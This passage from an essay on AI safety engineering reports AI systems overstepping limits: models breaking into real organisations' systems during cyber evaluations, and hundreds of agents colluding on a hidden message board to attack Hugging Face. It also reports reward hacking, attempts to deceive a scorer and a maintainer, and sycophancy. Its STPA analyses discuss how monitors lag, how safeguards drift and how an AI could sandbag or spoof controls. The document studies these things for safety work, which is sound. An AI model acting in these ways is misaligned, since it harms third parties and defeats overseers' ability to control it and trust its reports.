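The transcripts suggest this happened partly because a manager agent divided the work, and constraints it didn't write into a subtask tended to disappear. For example, an agent preparing financial projections had no instruction to consider who might get hurt. Some agents did raise ethical concerns by email, but others ignored them and stopped including them in later messages. This is similar to the missing requirement in the refund shop, except that here the requirement got lost when the manager divided the job.

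*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied the two software tasks in more detail, with five Claude models. In one task, an agent or a team writes a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions ask for a program that catches at least 95% of cases and keeps the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, but treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget allows treatment for only 14. The two goals conflict by design, and the experiment measures which one the agent or team sacrifices. The other task is a news recommender, where the most popular articles are mostly misinformation.

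Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, who could not message one another. The table gives the team's safety score minus the single agent's, in percentage points:

| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | about −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | between −12 and −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | between −12 and −17 |
| Opus 4.1 | about −5 | between −12 and −17 |
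| Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 | between −12 and −17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, has the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A hospital that had tested it only as a single agent could not have predicted what the team would do, and a good team result on the news task would have misled the hospital about how the team would perform on sepsis.

Srinivasan and colleagues think much of the gap comes from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. After adjusting for whether any agent had done these three things, the difference fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.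 This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the language model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels. The explanation also fit the news recommender less well.

Their attempts to close the gap bear on the argument about missing requirements. The instructions for the sepsis task already stated the overall requirement, but the teams' safety scores still rose by about 15 points on average when the project manager also wrote it up in a safety document for all the programmers. Scores rose by about 26 points when one programmer was instead made responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any part of it. Both measures together raised scores by about 32 points and were the most reliable choice across models. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers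 were told to look for safety problems.

For these teams, putting a safety lead in charge of the requirement worked better than writing it down in a document. But the document did not set exact contracts, and software that rejected any program with too many missed cases might have worked better than either. On the news task, neither the document nor the safety lead helped consistently without the other.

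### When the parts did predict the whole

In some of the same experiments, a single agent's behaviour predicted the team's behaviour well. When Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on the business proposals shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap on the sepsis task almost disappeared. In these cases, training the component better had largely fixed the team's behaviour. On the news recommender, however, the newer model made single agents and teams more cautious by the same amount, so the gap stayed at 0.14.

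They found no general gap for two OpenAI models either. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, so testing the single agent would have revealed the problem. These results count against any claim that interactions always make things worse. But researchers had to test both arrangements to find out whether interactions made things worse in each case, and nobody has yet offered a rule that would have predicted the results.

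Engineers can sometimes design a system so that checking individual components is enough to rule out a hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that must stay within a set region of airspace. A conventional navigation system checks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it starts to leave. If those two systems work, the aircraft stays inside the region whatever the AI at the controls does. Similarly, a payment service that never pays out more than an order's value would prevent the refund shop from overpaying, whatever its AI does.

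A component-layer map can easily record a guard like this, and tests of the guard reveal a lot about the whole system, but only about the property the guard enforces. The aircraft could stay within its boundary and still hit another aircraft there, and the payment service would not stop the shop from refunding a customer whose parcel had arrived.

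## What the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about models and systems

Researchers running an experiment decide in advance which parts to vary, but investigators of an incident have to separate the causes afterwards, often using records that the company involved has chosen to release. AI developers have published detailed accounts of several incidents since 2025, from which readers can work out what the model did, what the surrounding system allowed and what people in the organisation decided. Readers can also look for a single change that would have prevented the harm. As in the refund shop, that change may need to be made somewhere other than where the hazard arose.

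### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that people use through ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, a pattern that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

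OpenAI adjusts its chat models partly through reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each answer. Staff test many small training changes separately, then combine them in one model. In April these included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

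For example, suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 3 points below a frank one, and each of three new signals scores it 1.25 points above. Adding any two of the new signals gives the flattering answer only 2.5 points, so the frank answer still scores higher. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.75 points and training begins to favour it. Tests of each new signal alone, or of every pair, would have missed the problem. This example simplifies the real update, in which not every change was a reward signal. For instance, OpenAI has seen user memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

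The interaction was between ingredients of a single model. A component-layer map would probably place all the changes under "model". The flaw was in the finished model's weights, so testing the model could have revealed it.

None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were working on related problems. The standard evaluations looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' doubts and launched the new version, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

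The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured what users liked, and users' liking for agreeable answers had probably helped cause the fault during training. The test therefore probably shared a weakness with the training it was meant to check, much like the stacked layers that all miss the same attacks.

A sycophancy test that could block a release is the change most likely to have prevented the launch. Deferring to the expert testers would also have worked this time, but a company that held back every update that felt slightly off might hold back many good ones. OpenAI has since committed to adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treating behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is qualitative.

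OpenAI's first remedy in April, however, was to change the system prompt, not the model's weights. It did this late on the Sunday after the release and says the change quickly reduced much of the harm. Restoring the earlier model took about another 24 hours.

### Tests with an open connection

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar incidents. It found three, across six runs, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them.

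Each evaluation was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that the environment was a simulation and had no internet access. In fact it did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that provided the environment. Neither company knew. The three models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real:

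| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs of a real target |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Identified the system as real in all four runs, and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Considered that the internet might be real, then reasoned its way back to a simulation |
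| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then took the year on the system clocks, 2026, as evidence that somebody had staged the scene. Anthropic thinks the most recent model's behaviour is consistent with newer models responding better, but warns that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison.

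Responsibility for isolating the tests was split between two companies. Anthropic wrote the prompt that ruled out internet access, and Irregular supplied the environment. Anthropic lists precautions that could have helped, such as checking every route to the internet before the first run and watching the logs during the tests. It says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which commits it to making repairs but doesn't settle who was at fault.

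It is also unclear whether a component failed. Anthropic writes of both a "misconfiguration" and a "misunderstanding". If the two companies had agreed on a sealed environment, Irregular's environment did not meet its specification. If they understood the agreement differently, each may have done its job as it understood it, and the flaw was in the agreement. In both cases the prompt did not match the network, and nobody could have discovered this by examining the model.

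Another developer had the same problem with the same contractor. OpenAI (2026) reports that its models reached the public internet, although their instructions also ruled out access. Irregular notified OpenAI of the incident on 29 July. A fictional target's name happened to match a real website's address, as in the Opus 4.7 runs, and a model broke into the real site. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents at other labs "from the same testing environment". Anthropic later counted a fourth incident of its own, and all four took place in evaluations from one partner with the same kind of misconfiguration. Anthropic then used Claude to examine 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as severe.

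Models from two developers, trained separately, went wrong in much the same way in one contractor's environment, which is good evidence of a common cause outside the models. Developers hire outside testers partly to find what their own staff would miss, but these incidents show that an evaluator with several large customers can pass one mistake on to all of them.

Testers could have prevented all these incidents, whichever model they were testing, if they had checked from inside each test machine, before the first run, that it could not reach the internet. Better training would have helped less, because even the internal research model, which behaved best of the three, stopped only after it had broken into a company's application.

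Anthropic concludes that the incidents were closer to a failure of the harness and operations than to a failure of alignment. It has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the facts mostly support it, because Claude was instructed to attack whatever held the flag and was given a false statement about where it was. The exception is Opus 4.7, which continued after its own reasoning had identified the systems as real, and the false statement doesn't explain that. Anthropic also accepts that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour by going to such lengths to publish its package, whatever it had inferred about its environment, and plans more training on this.

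### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident that prompted Anthropic's search was larger, and its causes are harder to separate. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the internet, but between 11 and 13 July some of them compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

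OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to its premises for six days. Two were from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

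**The models.** In its technical report, OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to training. Agents sometimes found a shortcut or used the infrastructure around them in unintended ways, and were rewarded for it, which made them more likely to do it again. This is reward hacking, as in the example of the office robot that disables its own vision. Over one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed out-of-bounds infrastructure more often, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between them also became more frequent. Wijk and colleagues also found that some agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway.

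**The surrounding system.** All the agents obtained software through a shared internal service, which gave them a place to exchange messages. OpenAI had switched off the filters it uses in its products to measure what the models could do without them. It had also given agents tasks that may have been impossible. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that worked longer were more likely to end up on the board.

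**The organisation.** People at OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining unauthorised internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. A week later the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI took it offline, closed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the next day agents had set up a new message board. OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for incident detection and response had not grasped the significance of the agents' communication. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed and failed to act on several warnings. A CAST analysis would also cover what the responders knew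 on 27 June and why continuing seemed reasonable to them.

The agents achieved more together than they could have separately. Wijk and colleagues found that some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. One agent became a coordinator and issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Testing agents individually would not have revealed these behaviors or the safety gap in the sepsis teams.

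Accounts differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. In their reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way, but as far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. So the agents had a wrong process model too, and they spent much of their effort trying to deceive a safeguard that did not exist. If this account is right, storing the answers more securely would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

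Any of several changes might have prevented the incident. OpenAI could have removed the 198 unsolved tasks, but it would have struggled to tell the impossible ones from the difficult ones, and a developer needs difficult tasks to notice that a new model has become more dangerous. It could also have stopped rewarding shortcuts in training if it had found them in time, but it found many of them only when it reviewed past runs after the incident.

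OpenAI could also have changed the scaffold. In preliminary experiments, using the harness and system prompt from its coding product could reduce the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level. This is a very large effect for a change that doesn't touch the weights, though the figure comes from OpenAI, which sells the product. Even that reduction might not be enough when many agents run at once, and ExploitGym launched tens of thousands.

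Suppose 1% of agents would try to break out in the bare harness and 0.01% in the commercial one. Among 20,000 agents, the expected number of attempts falls from 200 to 2. If the agents act independently, the chance that at least one tries is still about 86% (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰). A single agent may be enough if it leaves its discoveries where other agents can find them.

The best-supported change would have been to stop the evaluation in late June and restart it only once somebody understood why supposedly isolated agents were cooperating. OpenAI already had enough evidence to ask that question. The length of the pause matters because OpenAI did stop briefly in July and repair the weaknesses it knew about, but agents were on the public internet again within two days of the restart. A longer pause would have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have changed what the model had learned, and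 the model might have behaved the same way in the next evaluation with a similar gap.

### The same test with different models

It would be a mistake to conclude that the model hardly matters once somebody has left a connection open. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own in July 2026, and its figures allow a comparison between models. It ran seven models on simulated networks, with internet access switched on deliberately so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts the occasions on which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations:

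| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive the human maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

About 21% of Mythos 5's runs included an unsanctioned action, compared with about 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Since AISI tested all the models in one evaluation, the open connection can't by itself explain the difference. However, the runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Some prompts were also misconfigured, which made the task seem impossible within its limits. If Mythos 5 received more of these prompts than the other models did, that could explain part of the gap, though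 AISI found the same behaviour in some runs with correct instructions.

On 28 September, AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra from a simulation with no real targets. Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software the victim relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The increase can be attributed to the model only if all the models had the same prompt, tools and working time. Even then, part of the increase could come from greater skill rather than a stronger tendency to try.

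OpenAI's own tests had the opposite result. In realistic browsing and workplace settings, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives figures from one of these tests, a simulation of 54,218 tasks. Reviewers raised 73 of the more serious flags for Sol and 34 for Astra, although Astra received more flags for searching for credentials. Socket has an interest in the subject because it sells security software, but it concludes only that better behaviour in the tested settings does not establish that Astra will stay within its limits in every setting.

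So Astra looks about half as bad as Sol in simulated office work, but worse than earlier OpenAI models in AISI's simulation. Different definitions may explain some of this, since a flagged action in a workplace task is not the same as a supply-chain attack. The ranking of Mythos and Sol also reverses between tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports AISI's earlier finding that Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of cyber evaluation runs and the older Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

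These results support the model-level view in one respect, because replacing only the model can greatly change the danger. They give less support to ranking models by safety without specifying a setting. A customer who chose Astra because of the workplace tests could have a good model for office work that is a bad choice for an agent that maintains software.

### Repairing the model or its surroundings

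The organisations responded differently, partly because they control different things. AISI tests models but doesn't train them, so its remedies are all outside the model. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that every task can be solved in the intended way. It also admits that it did not reconsider the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. The same pattern occurred at Shell Moerdijk, where a judgement about the catalyst stayed in force after the catalyst had changed.

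Anthropic and OpenAI could work on both their models and the systems around them. Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and promised extra training, closer monitoring and stricter checks on its contractors. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also lists a temporary halt in training and organisational changes. OpenAI plans more secure research infrastructure, more monitoring, better alignment training and a central process for responding to incidents.

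Two decisions that OpenAI reports from July 2026 show the difference between system-level and model-level repair more clearly. At the system level, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all and allowed models back into use only for particular workloads, with restrictions on their environment, network access and prompts. At the model level, it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, and of models derived from it, and moved the weights into restricted storage.

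It makes sense to pause and improve containment when the same weakness would be dangerous with any capable model. Withdrawing a model makes sense when it keeps exceeding its limits in settings where others don't. The Hugging Face incident gave OpenAI reasons for both. AISI likewise followed its incident report with two posts, one on the security of its evaluations and another, on 23 October, on why Mythos 5 attempted the attack.

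### Why the cases don't add up to a percentage

The share of these incidents attributed to interactions would depend heavily on how one counts them. The accounts above include eight: the ChatGPT update, Anthropic's four, OpenAI's one with Irregular, AISI's one, and the attack on Hugging Face. Five of the eight (63%) involve one contractor's environment. If those five count as a single case, that environment accounts for one of four cases (25%).

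Most of the incidents also have several causes, each of which may have been necessary. The attack on Hugging Face might not have happened if the model had been less persistent, if the tasks had been solvable, if each agent had used separate services, or if the decision on 27 June had been different. An analyst could defensibly attribute the attack to the model, the system or the organisation, but calculating percentages by cause means assigning each incident only one.

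The cases are not a representative sample either. Seven of the eight come from cyber evaluations in which the testers had deliberately switched off protections. Such evaluations produce transcripts that a company can search later, and Anthropic searched its own only after OpenAI's disclosure. Two of the three organisations it first identified had not noticed the intrusion, and it had not yet been able to reach the third. If a pharmacist approves a stale prescription in an ordinary medical practice, there may be no transcript and no AI company looking for one. So interactions with ordinary users and workplaces are probably underrepresented, but nobody knows by how much.

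Finally, outsiders know more about the agents' behaviour than about the decisions around them. Wijk and colleagues could examine about 1,300 transcripts, but their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies and the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the researchers report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in cases they point out. Most of what the public knows about the warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI itself.

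METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine whether specific training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, which safeguards were active, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the causes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. To estimate what share of incidents had a given type of cause, investigators would have to investigate every incident in a defined group this way and assign causes by the same rules. The group would also have to include incidents that companies had not voluntarily disclosed.

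## What STPA has found, and where it stops

An investigator who applied STPA to the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 would already know how each one ended, so the exercise couldn't show whether the method would have given a warning. Engineers in other industries have run fairer tests, in which analysts used STPA and an older method on the same system. These tests are few, and their flaws limit what an AI developer can learn from them.

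### A fire at a fertiliser plant

Leveson considers a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues the most scientific comparison. It concerned a system, controlled by both people and automation, for removing carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, a team of specialists had examined the system with HAZOP, which uses prompts to look for departures from a design. People with decades of HAZOP experience led the work, and independent reviewers checked the results for omissions. The team came up with 436 actions, mostly about things like alarms, automatic interlocks and procedures.

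The plant later had a hydrogen fire. One contributing cause was the lack of a requirement that a valve supplying seal gas close whenever the methanator, a reactor that turns leftover carbon oxides into methane, shut down automatically. None of the 436 actions dealt with this.

Another team then applied STPA to the same system. Its members knew nothing about the fire and could use only information from before the plant started up. They anticipated the causes of the fire and recommended changes that would have prevented it. The team had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and took less than half the time, although it knew the plant less well.

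Both teams found ordinary faults such as a blocked valve. The HAZOP team did worse on hazards in the intended design, such as missing logic in the automation or two controllers giving conflicting commands. This makes sense because a search for departures from a design can easily miss a command the design never included. STPA analysts ask of every control action what would happen if it were missing.

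However, HAZOP had already missed an important hazard at this plant, so on that hazard STPA could only do better or equally badly. To learn which method misses more, researchers would also need to test whether STPA teams find the serious hazards at plants where HAZOP teams had found them. The result shows that STPA can find a dangerous omission that experts using HAZOP missed, but not how often this happens.

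Leveson created STAMP, so she isn't a neutral judge, but she acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist and that the published ones have methodological weaknesses. Often they compare an expert HAZOP team with people who are new to STPA, or they use a very simple system. Inexperience would make STPA look worse than it is, but the choice of the fertiliser plant probably made it look better.

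### Three methods and 21 students

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with fault tree analysis (FTA) and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). In FTA, analysts start from an accident and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it. In FMEA, they start from each component and identify how it might fail and what would follow.

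The participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, in three groups of seven. The groups looked for safety requirements in the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and a device that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. Each group used every method once, on a different system each time, and had two hours for each analysis.

| | STPA | FMEA | FTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of all the requirements found | 44% | 33% | 23% |
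| Average share of the types of requirement found | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Average time | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

The students found about 36% more requirements with STPA than with FMEA, but STPA took about 23% longer, so on these averages they found only about 10% more per minute. STPA's advantage over FTA was larger. The students rated the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

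Even the modest figure is uncertain. Each group submitted one list, so there were only three lists per method. The students had little experience of safety analysis, and the STPA groups used almost all of their two hours, so they may have run out of time. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also had no independent list of the real hazards to check against. They compared what the methods produced, so a long list of minor requirements could beat a short list of vital ones. They sorted the requirements into types partly with Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which could favour STPA. A student in their research group was also developing software for STPA, though they did not invent the method themselves.

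### Google's quota program

Large software systems are a closer comparison to AI, because their parts don't wear out and their designs change constantly. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) explain why Google adopted STPA. (SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping the company's services running.) Google's engineers have traditionally given each service an error budget, a small amount of failure they will tolerate. The budget for leaks of private data is zero, so making them rare isn't enough.

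Their main example is a program that reduces the computing resources reserved for services that don't use them all. In 2021 it received wrong information about a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. The program held the change for several weeks to give somebody time to intervene, but it didn't notify anyone that a change was pending. When the cut took effect, it caused a significant outage.

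The program had worked as its designers intended, but they had paid more attention to how it adjusted quotas than to how it learned what a service was using. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that when Google's engineers run STPA, they also often find that the commands are better understood than the feedback. The weeks of delay also illustrate why Leveson separates hazards from losses. During those weeks the system was in a hazardous state but nobody had suffered a loss, so an engineer looking for the hazard could still have prevented the outage.

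Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, cites a pilot that Falzone and Thomas described in 2021. Two Google engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects. Finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If each engineer spent half their time on it, the pilot took about five person-months. Falzone and Treynor Sloss put the later effort at "engineer-weeks of work per analysis", and report that the analyses have found hundreds of scenarios before any of them led to an outage. People also have to learn the method. Google began with a class of 40 employees in 2021 and later developed its own training, although plenty of courses already existed.

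So a large software company has the resources to use STPA and can find useful things with it. Google's figures are weaker evidence on whether STPA is better than the alternatives, since they don't include what a team using another method would have found in the same time. Also, not all of the hundreds of scenarios would have led to an outage if Google had left them alone.

### A coding agent inside an AI company

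Researchers have only recently begun to apply these methods to the most advanced AI models. Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent working inside an AI company and concluded that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies an imaginary AI company whose engineers use an agent to write code. The agent can change the company's own software, possibly including the software that trains and tests later models. The paper defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop such changes in time to prevent serious harm. It assumes that the company already takes precautions, such as logging what agents do, restricting where at least some of them run, and normally requiring a person to review code before it goes into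 use.

One of their methods, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), looks for gaps in an early description of how people will control a system. AI companies don't publish such a description, so Carlucci and colleagues assembled one from developers' safety frameworks, their reports on particular models, and the law. The sources were fairly detailed about access controls and monitoring but much vaguer about who is responsible for the rules. They named nobody to carry out four control actions:

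- keeping the access policy up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk and producing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI's work
- reporting incidents

The second item matters to outsiders in particular, because the law already requires these assessments and summaries.

The sources also describe several safeguards without saying who writes the rules they enforce. One is a list of commands that an agent may run without asking. Suppose engineers add one reasonable command to this list every week. A reviewer who looks at each addition separately might approve them all, and after a year the agent would have 52 new permissions that nobody had considered together.

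Carlucci and colleagues found a similar imbalance in decisions about deployment. The documents name someone who can widen deployment, by allowing temporary use of a model before an audit, but nobody with matching authority to narrow it. An engineer who is worried about an agent should know whom to contact, at any hour, to get it restricted.

These are gaps in public documents, and the companies may have undisclosed people in these roles. OpenAI blocked its evaluation from running after the attack on Hugging Face, so somebody there had the power to do so. But outsiders can't check who had that power beforehand, or what it would have taken for them to use it in June.

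Carlucci and colleagues used STPA to examine what happens when a safety team stops an agent too late. Staff may recognise the danger but have to wait for the company's decision procedure, or the warning may sit in a queue. The public sources describe a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. If an agent made a change every two minutes, it would make about 15 changes before anyone could learn about the first. Testing the stop command would not reveal this problem, because the command could work and still come too late. Whether it does depends on how fast the agent works compared with the people and software watching it.

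### How safeguards weaken through ordinary work

Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to study how normal variation in people's work can combine to create a hazard even if every control works. They divide the work into functions, such as writing or reviewing code, and trace how the output of each affects the others. They then ask what happens when several functions are at the looser end of their acceptable range at the same time.

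In the imaginary company, all the main functions depend on policies that people adjust over months. Engineers grant exceptions so that work can continue. They remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The review rules stay the same while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but productivity pressure and growing trust influence all of them, so the safeguards weaken together.

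Suppose the company's reviewers have eight hours a day between them to check 40 changes, or 12 minutes for each. If the agent's output grows to 160 changes a day, they have three minutes for each. The policy still requires a person to review every change, so an auditor who read it would see no difference.

Carlucci and colleagues describe three other ways in which safeguards could lose their value:

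- A new model arrives overnight, but the monitoring still suits the old one.
- Code and tests that the agent wrote become the standard by which people judge its later work. If the agent has a systematic bias, the tests may come to share it.
- Reviewers receive the agent's explanation together with its code, so they check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging it independently.

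More time wouldn't fully solve the last problem, because even a careful reviewer has already read what the agent claims to have done. The company could try having reviewers look at the code before they read the agent's claims. This change would be hard to think of while looking only at the model.

A company can watch for this kind of drift. Carlucci and colleagues suggest measuring how long it takes to respond to an alert, how many exceptions exist and how old they are, and how much agent-written code there is per reviewer. They propose publishing summaries of these figures and giving the details to an auditor in confidence, since an attacker could also use the details.

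### Candidates, not confirmed hazards

Nobody has shown that these hazards exist at a real AI company. Carlucci and colleagues worked entirely from public documents, so they could study only how companies describe the work. That is a particular problem for FRAM, a method for studying how people actually work. The researchers also had to drop FRAM's usual assumption that technology behaves consistently, because an AI agent's output varies so much.

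The results depend on the analysts' judgement too. Someone else could reasonably draw a different control structure from the same documents and find different hazards. The analysts used language models at several points, for instance to propose loss scenarios and group them. People reviewed the output, but reviewers can more easily reject a bad suggestion than notice a missing one. Carlucci and colleagues accept that using the models may have skewed what they considered, and they describe the scenarios and patterns as candidates.

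They chose not to rank the hazards because the data needed on frequency and severity isn't public. This is honest, but it leaves a company with a long list and no advice about where to begin. To their credit, they also report ideas that didn't work. They dropped one pattern, in which an agent leaks data through side effects, because it was unrealistic with the safeguards they had assumed, and another because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

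They say that all three methods produced findings that would not have come from analysing the model alone. This is true almost by definition, since testing a model can't show who has the authority to pause it. A harder test would be whether STECA finds more than an experienced auditor who reads the same documents without it. An auditor might well notice that nobody is in charge of incident reporting. It is harder to notice that several safeguards are drifting in the same direction, and a structured method seems more likely to help with that.

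### Prompts for finding causes

An analyst who knows about aircraft or chemical plants may not know the unusual ways in which AI can escape control. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, try to help with a table of prompts. The analyst uses them in the last step of STPA, when looking for the causes of an unsafe control action. The prompts cover each part of the control loop:

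| Part of the loop | An example of a cause to consider |
|---|---|
| How people choose their actions | They know they should switch the AI off, but they depend on it too much to do so. |
| What people believe about the AI | They underestimate its abilities, perhaps because it deliberately did badly in tests. |
| The AI and what surrounds it | The AI has goals of its own and obeys only commands that don't interfere with them. |
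| The route for commands | The AI manipulates the authentication check so that a real controller appears to be an impostor. |

Some of the prompts describe familiar problems in safety engineering, such as a government that relaxes its rules after a few years without an accident, when the good record may have been luck. Others describe situations that would be unusual in a chemical plant. In one, the AI understands the designer's purpose better than its controller does and refuses a command because obeying it would create a hazard. An analyst who assumed that every refusal was dangerous would miss this possibility.

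Barrett and colleagues tried the prompts on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They found the table easy to use, and many of its rows applied. But they wrote the table themselves, and they didn't compare the results with those of an analyst who worked without it. They don't claim their framework is the best possible.

The table also covers only a simple arrangement, in which people control a system containing AI while it operates. It leaves out the managers and regulators above those people and the ways several agents might work together. An analyst using the table to study the Hugging Face attack would need to look elsewhere for much of what made the attack unusual.

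These studies of frontier AI are not fully independent of one another. Sean Fillingham worked on both Carlucci and colleagues' analysis and Barrett and colleagues' table, and both teams thank Mylius for his comments or advice. Their agreement that STPA is useful for AI is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

### An agent that works against its controllers

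A capable AI agent whose aims differ from its developer's might conceal what it is doing, mislead the people who review its work, or wait until nobody is watching. Reactors and Google's quota program have no intent to deceive their operators or cause failures, so it is reasonable to doubt whether methods from aviation and chemical engineering can deal with an agent that might.

FRAM isn't suited to analyzing an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. The method assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent would violate this assumption. None of the patterns they found requires one. Safeguards can gradually weaken around a well-behaved model, although a hostile model could get past the weakened safeguards more easily.

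Leveson's better answer is that STPA covers intentional causes as well as accidental ones. Analysts look for any scenario that leads to a loss, so they can use STPA for security as well as safety. In the invented prescription service, the pharmacist might approve a dangerous medicine because the agent's summary was out of date, or because the agent had deliberately omitted a test result. In both cases she has a false belief about the patient, and an analyst using STPA asks how she could have formed it.

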